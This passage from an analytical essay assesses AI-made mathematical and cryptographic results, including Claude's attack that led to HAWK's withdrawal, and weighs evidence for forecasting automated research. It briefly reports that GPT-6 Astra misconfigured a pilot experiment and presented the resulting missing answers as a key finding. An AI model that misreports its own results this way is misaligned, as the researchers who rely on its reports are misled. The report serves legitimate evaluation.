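By 4 May, three weeks after the first proof, Alexeev and colleagues had used the method to settle a second conjecture from 1966 and a revised form of the Banks–Martin conjecture, which specialists had regarded as a unifying statement for the area. They also had a shorter proof of Lichtman's theorem that no primitive set of numbers above 1 has a larger total weight than the primes.

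All of that came from people who had a stake in the method, including Price, Lichtman and Tao. Use by others is better evidence. Przemek Chojecki, working with GPT-5.4, answered problem 858 with similar techniques, and Will Sawin and Ofir Gorodetsky found versions of the results for polynomials and for permutations. But Alexeev and colleagues see no way to apply the method to a related question Erdős asked, about sets of real numbers that only approximately avoid dividing one another, because without exact divisibility there is no obvious sequence to build.

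Mathematicians put OpenAI's unit-distance proof to use just as quickly. Quanta Magazine reports that four of them, including Bloom, applied related techniques to the sum-product conjecture, which says that for any set of numbers, at least one of the set of pairwise sums and the set of pairwise products must be very large. They found sets of real numbers for which both are smaller than expected. The conjecture is still open for whole numbers. Their result is strong evidence that the proof is important, because the conjecture was a long-standing problem in its own right.

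Early follow-ups deserve somewhat less weight, however, because a model can try a new method on a long list of problems in an afternoon. Several quick applications may show only that the method is easy to apply, not that many people needed it. Follow-ups are stronger evidence if they answered questions that people cared about before the method existed. Use in a single project, as with NASA's evolved antennas, is also weaker evidence than use across a field.

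### HAWK and consequences outside the paper

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) presented two results from Claude Mythos Preview. Each cost about $100,000 in model use, but they differ greatly in importance.

| | HAWK | AES |
|---|---|---|
| What Claude attacked | A proposed standard for digital signatures | A weakened form of the most widely used cipher, with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling |
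| Improvement | Breaking the smallest version takes about 2³⁸ steps instead of 2⁶⁴ | An attack 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one |
| How people checked it | By running the code | Two researchers worked for nearly a month |
| Effect | The designers withdrew HAWK | No change to anything in use |

HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by the US standards agency NIST to find digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Its secret key rests on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, which HAWK hides by transforming it. An attacker has to recognise the original grid in the transformed one. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry would help an attacker, but not that anyone could find one in HAWK's grid. Claude found one. Straznickas and Weis (2026), both Anthropic researchers, show that it reduces the attack to finding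 the shortest step between points in a grid with about half as many dimensions. They then recover the key using methods by Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, and by Daan van Gent and Ludo Pulles.

The work took about 60 hours. The person in charge had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on keeping track of ideas and choosing software. One of Claude's agents dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another agent made it work.

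According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a cryptographer confirmed the attack about five hours after it appeared on NIST's public mailing list, and the designers withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the post. They had longer than that to decide, because Anthropic had told them about the attack in June. Still, their withdrawal is better evidence than praise that the result matters, because it meant giving up years of their own work.

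Some headlines overstated the damage. Ars Technica's *Mythos attack on 3rd-round PQC algorithm candidate puts it out of commission* (2026) called HAWK "broken", but in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Ducas says that it was not completely broken and that people could still use it securely. This would require keys about twice as long, though, which removes the efficiency that was HAWK's main attraction.

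The consequences also depend on what would have happened without Claude. In February, Mattsson (2026), in *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, already expected NIST to pass over HAWK, because two of NIST's current or planned standards were also based on lattices. NIST nevertheless kept HAWK among the nine candidates for its third round, but said that its novel security assumptions needed to be better understood. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that HAWK had had a real chance.

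Van Gent, who had been working on an attack himself, believes only one modest step was missing, and Ducas says three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A person reached similar results later the same week. Van Gent and Ducas may be inclined to play down the last step, and an attack is easier to find once people know it exists. Still, someone would probably have found the weakness before HAWK came into wide use. If so, the attack mattered mainly because it came early and saved other people from evaluating or building on a flawed design.

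*Some notes about Anthropic's new results* also separates importance from originality. It calls the HAWK attack "very meaningful" even though the attack used no fundamentally new mathematics. It gives much less credit to the AES attack, which needed a cleverer trick and was far harder to check. To use the AES attack, an attacker would first need the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, which is far beyond what is practical.

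### What a judge can say, and when

In the first month, a judge can state exactly what a result settles and what it leaves open. For example, the Jacobian counterexample leaves the two-dimensional case open. The judge can also report who wanted the answer beforehand, what named specialists think, what interest they have in saying so, and whether anyone has already had to act on the result. On 29 July it was fair to write that the attack had removed HAWK from NIST's competition and affected no system in use. In April it was fair to write that the proof for problem 1196 settled a 1966 conjecture and that Tao thought the method might be useful elsewhere, but calling it a breakthrough in number theory would have been a guess.

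Over the first year, the judge can look for people outside the original team who rely on the result rather than merely cite it. A result is hard to build on until someone has understood it. In a blog post about *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, Tao (2026) distinguishes generating and verifying a proof, which AI tools made very fast in this case, from digesting it, which still takes experts much longer. A lack of follow-ups in the early months may therefore reflect how well the result has been explained more than how much it matters. For HAWK, the judge can watch whether its designers find a version that is both safe and efficient. Ducas says that without the pressure of the competition they can now take the time to understand these ideas properly.

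After several years, a judge can ask whether the result has changed how people work, and may have to reverse an earlier verdict. The software-repair system that won gold at the Humies in 2009 looked like a success until Qi and colleagues re-examined its repairs in 2015. A result can also gain importance. Claude's attack on weakened AES depends on a fingerprint that Claude named a Möbius Bridge. The fingerprint is the same for all 256 possible values of something the attacker would otherwise have to guess. In 2026 the attack is a modest improvement on work from 2013. If cryptographers later use the Möbius Bridge against more rounds of the cipher, it could matter more than the attack on HAWK.

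## Using discoveries to forecast automated research

In automated research, AI systems carry out a whole project, from choosing the question to defending the result. A verified discovery is evidence that automated research is close only if we would be less likely to see that discovery when automated research is still far away.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will automate most research in some field by 2030. AI then proves the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, which the forecaster thinks had a 60% chance of happening if the 2030 forecast is true and a 30% chance if it is false. The proof doubles the odds from 1:4 to 1:2, raising the probability to 33%. A proof of a second famous theorem two weeks later should add much less, because a system that can prove one such theorem can probably prove another, whether or not the forecast is true. Suppose instead that a system had chosen its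 own question in biology and answered it with experiments, and that the forecaster put the chances of this at 40% and 4%. That would multiply the odds by ten and raise the probability from 20% to 71%. These numbers are invented, but people who disagree about what AI discoveries mean mostly disagree about how much more likely each discovery is if the forecast is true than if it is false.

### The case for a large update

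The results became harder very quickly. In 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5 as a help to researchers "under expert oversight", and warned that its case studies were not a systematic sample. In January 2026 models were solving Erdős problems that few people had ever worked on. By November a mathematician working with Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. These systems were general-purpose language models, which people also use to write code and summarise documents.

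In some cases people also contributed very little. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, Anthropic's August result on the zeta function began when an employee without training in mathematics told a then-unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis and gave it no mathematical guidance. The model generated more than 600 initial ideas, divided the work among about 60 agents and wrote about 31 million tokens, or some 23 million words. It reached only a partial result, and mathematicians then condensed the argument. Sorting through many ideas and settling for a weaker theorem is closer to research than answering a set question.

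Most research is incremental, so AI could automate a large part of it without proving famous theorems. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of ordinary agents a topic, access to papers and software, and an instruction to make "real, correct, useful progress", but no scientific ideas. The agents wrote notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers found no major scientific error in the work they had checked, but much of it was still unchecked.

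They also argue that a model's failure is evidence only about that model on that date, whereas a capability lasts because later models add to it. This is a good reason to discount a failure from 2024, but not a failure that recurs in each new generation of models.

### The case for a small one

Most of the successes are in areas where someone can check an answer easily, such as proofs, counterexamples, packings and faster programs. Gusev and Bernal Neira's experiment had the same limit. In a sixth area, which needed a laboratory, their agents could only propose experiments.

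A quick check matters because it lets a system retry after it fails. Suppose a project has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 46% of the time, which is OpenAI's estimate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Without any check, the chance of getting all ten right is about 0.04%. With a perfect check and up to five tries at each step, it is about 62%. Retries help less in practice because attempts at the same problem aren't independent. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved some Erdős conjectures on every attempt and most of them on none. Still, the same agent could do well in mathematics and almost never finish a project in a field where each check takes a year.

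Much of research also happens before there is anything to check. King points out that people usually give a predictive model its problem, data and measure of success, so the model doesn't decide which question to ask or design a decisive experiment. He thinks AI can already do the individual parts of science and the remaining problem is to integrate them. King has built robot scientists for more than 20 years and believes progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule.

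Mathematical ability is also an imperfect guide to other abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The three-point gap is small, but it is relevant to forecasts of automated research because much of AI research is software engineering.

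AI research is somewhere between mathematics and biology in how easily its results can be checked. A training run produces a score, so a program can often check whether an idea worked, but the run may be expensive and the score may not measure what the researchers wanted. Someone forecasting AI research can look at measurements of the work itself.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, tracks how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimated how many tasks the agents finished without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

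| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied widely by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models and serve them to users. Programmers can test such code, so ease of checking doesn't fully explain where agents succeed.

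The rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. The rate will be high if researchers delegate only what they expect agents to manage, even if agents can do little of the job. It can also fall while agents improve if researchers start delegating harder tasks. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better choices of task could explain part of the doubling. According to The Rundown AI, an earlier set of figures from September left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

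Activity has grown much faster than any measure of results. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October agents were running for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. When the figure was 3.1 workdays, eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that OpenAI had not shown a matching rise in scientific output. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but researchers also had more computing power by then.

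Staff interviews bear more directly on who has the ideas. OpenAI's researchers complained about the agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas discussed in the interviews, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. Codex's reported role in those insights may be the most important finding for a forecaster, because it concerns the part of research that AI supposedly can't do. It is also among the hardest to verify, since it depends on what staff remember and how they divide credit.

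OpenAI sells these agents and benefits if they look capable, but it also published the 25% figure and the complaints. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that when the company released its September figures, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "led", which it estimates rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and some of the ratings came from Claude itself. METR, an outside evaluation group, then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as in the past, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained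 most of the acceleration. METR has less reason than Anthropic to overstate the result, but it had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The Rundown AI adds that gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to research with vaguer goals.

### Whether the work is good enough to use

Epoch AI gave models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it, so the score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the job.

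In one failure that is especially relevant to research, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. Lean would have rejected a comparable mistake in mathematics, but the researcher has to notice it in an experiment.

In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing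 a data centre.

Epoch AI has no model to sell, but its staff set the standard and graded attempts at their own jobs. The score of zero also leaves out some progress. Before the October results, the team removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, the score will stay at zero however much AI automates. Forecasters should therefore also count the removed tasks.

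### Where the bottleneck moves

Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said on average that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. According to Gusev and Bernal Neira, 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's output. The survey team concluded that AI moves the bottleneck to later stages, such as testing and checking.

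The scientists estimated their own savings, and Google sells AI, though reporting a growing backlog is unlikely to help it sell more. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* is more promotional. It covers more than 1,800 scientists who use ChatGPT, 98% of whom expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. That figure doesn't measure any actual speedup, and people who already use a product are likely to expect good things from it.

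Work records show a similar bottleneck in software companies. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms. Because the firms adopted AI tools at different times, Chen and Stratton could compare changes at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not. AI agents made coding more productive, but output rose by less because reviews took longer and a larger share of code needed revision. The evidence comes from software development rather than research, but it doesn't depend on people's impressions of how much time they saved.

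If AI does half of a project's work instantly, the project takes half as long. For the project to finish ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90% of the work instantly. AI could therefore prove many new theorems while speeding up cell biology only modestly, because experiments there still depend on people's work and the time cells take to grow.

### The precedent of genetic programming

Koza's list is the best-documented earlier case of one general method rivalling human work in many fields. Its progress depended on computing power, as progress at OpenAI partly does now. Like language models in mathematics, the method succeeded where a simulator or other evaluator could score candidate solutions.

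The rate is very different, however. Koza counted 76 results in about 15 years, whereas OpenAI released 372 groups of results at once in October 2026. Even if only the half that OpenAI had verified by then holds up, that is more than twice Koza's total, though the two lists use very different standards for what counts as a result.

The 76 results came from about 20 fields, so genetic programming was broad too. But people had to prepare it for each field by supplying the components and the simulator. Koza notes that many of the successes used representations that engineers in the field already worked with. A language model learns much of that knowledge in training, so one model can work on number theory, cryptography and leukaemia drugs with little preparation by the user.

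Genetic programming shows why it is risky to extrapolate from a count of discoveries. It produced discoveries for 15 years without coming close to automating research, and the number of entries for the Humies did not bear out Koza's forecast that the flow would grow. This was probably because people still had to find suitable problems and build evaluators. Software can now do part of that work. For example, it translated conjectures into Lean for FrontierMath Erdős. The earlier slowdown is therefore only weak evidence that current systems will slow down too.

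### Turning a discovery into a forecasting question

Small differences in wording can reverse the answer to a forecasting question. In 2022 the AI researcher Paul Christiano published two forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a six-problem contest for school students. He gave about an 8% chance that an AI system built before the contest would reach gold-medal level by 2025, and about a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. In July 2025, Liu reports, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold level by solving five of the six problems. The one they missed was the hardest by Christiano's definition, so the first event happened and the second did not.

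Christiano had defined the "hardest" problem in advance as problem 6, unless problem 6 was about algebra and problem 3 about combinatorics, in which case it was problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which only five contestants managed, but failed on problem 3. Without the rule, people would have argued about whether the forecast had come true. It also matters who does the grading. Former medallists graded OpenAI's 2025 proofs, whereas the contest's organisers certified Google DeepMind's.

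OpenAI's goal of building an "automated research intern" had no such safeguards. The company defined the term, measured its own progress and announced in September 2026 that it had succeeded. At that point, more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek.

The question "Will an AI system autonomously make a scientific discovery by the end of 2028?" is too loose. Under a lenient reading the answer is already yes, because Aletheia found four apparently new solutions to Erdős problems in December 2025. Someone could also have wrongly resolved it "yes" on Christmas morning 2025 because of problem 333, hours before a reader pointed out Erdős's 1977 paper. The theorem on the 1983 optimisation method could have been counted too, although Ernest Ryu sorted the model's good steps from its bad ones. Each phrase in the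 question therefore needs more exact wording.

| Loose wording | What it would wrongly count | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "an AI system" | Several systems that each succeed once | One system, whose model and harness the organisers fix before the first run |
| "autonomously" | Ryu's theorem, or the Riemann proof that Alpöge guided | People may set the field, budget and safety rules, and carry out laboratory steps that the system specifies. During a run they may not suggest ideas, correct work or choose among outputs. The organisers publish every message |
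| "make" | One success in thousands of attempts | At least 3 of 20 runs succeed, and the organisers publish all 20 |
| "scientific" | A proof of a conjecture that people picked from a list | The system chooses its own question, in a field where the answer needs new experiments |
| "discovery" | The solution to problem 333 | Specialists confirm the result, and nobody finds an earlier source in six months of searching |
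| "discovery" | A new result that nobody wants | Two of three specialists with no stake in the system judge it worth publishing in a good journal in their field |
| "by the end of 2028" | A result announced in time but corrected later | All runs end by 31 December 2028, and the question resolves on 31 July 2029 |

The hardest clause to write is the one about what people may do. Zheng and colleagues list what a participant may be allowed to do, including proposing, approving, redirecting and stopping. Someone who only approves each stage may still steer a project by refusing the bad ones. The organisers should therefore record every refusal and its reason, and count a run as failed if any refusal was for a scientific reason rather than a safety one.

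The question also needs a rule for what happens if nobody runs such a test. If it then resolved "no", a low forecast could mean either that AI can't do research or that nobody will pay for 20 runs. It is better to cancel the question and ask separately whether anyone will run the test. The figures of 3 and 20 are judgement calls, but a forecaster needs fixed numbers.

The revised question gives sensible answers on known cases. It excludes the unit-distance disproof because people set the problem and the answer needed no experiments, but this doesn't imply that the proof is unimportant. It would also exclude Robin's work on ripasudil because FutureHouse chose the disease. Having people do the bench work would not disqualify Robin.

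Such a strict question may also miss real progress, since a company might have a capable system but decline to publish its messages. It is therefore useful to ask a simpler question as well: "Will Epoch AI report before 2028 that one model resolved at least 10 of the 68 FrontierMath Erdős conjectures under the original limits of $300 and 72 hours each?" The best score so far is two. A conjecture shouldn't count if someone published its solution before the model's training data ended. This question is easy to resolve, but it measures only the ability to find proofs and write them in Lean.

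### Indicators to track together

No single indicator covers the whole of research, but several of them together would show whether progress is spreading beyond problems with cheap checks.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Open conjectures resolved on a fixed list | 2 of 68 | Epoch AI, with Bloom |
| Delegated four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents finish alone | 35% | OpenAI, on its own agents |
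| Tasks from Epoch's work done to its employee standard | None, apart from a chart task already removed | Epoch AI |
| Pace of improvement on clearly defined tasks | 1.9 times the historical rate | METR, on Anthropic |
| Scientists whose backlog of untested hypotheses grew or shrank | 41% grew, 25% shrank | Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech |
| Source of the main ideas behind a new model | People for GPT-6 Astra, with some help from Codex for GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's interviews with its staff |

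If the first two readings rise while the third and fifth barely change, AI is getting better at tasks that people define and check. Another famous proof should then change a forecast only a little. If models start to meet Epoch's standard on open-ended tasks and scientists' backlogs shrink, AI is probably taking over the judging and testing as well. A sustained shift in the last row would matter most for forecasts of automated AI research, because better models could then supply more of the ideas for their successors.

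These comparisons work only if the definitions stay the same. OpenAI has proposed that AI companies publish indicators of whether AI is speeding up AI development, but it updated its method for the November figures. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models have mastered. When companies change a measure, they could report the old one alongside the new one for a year. They could also let an outside group such as METR draw the sample of tasks and judge which ones succeeded.
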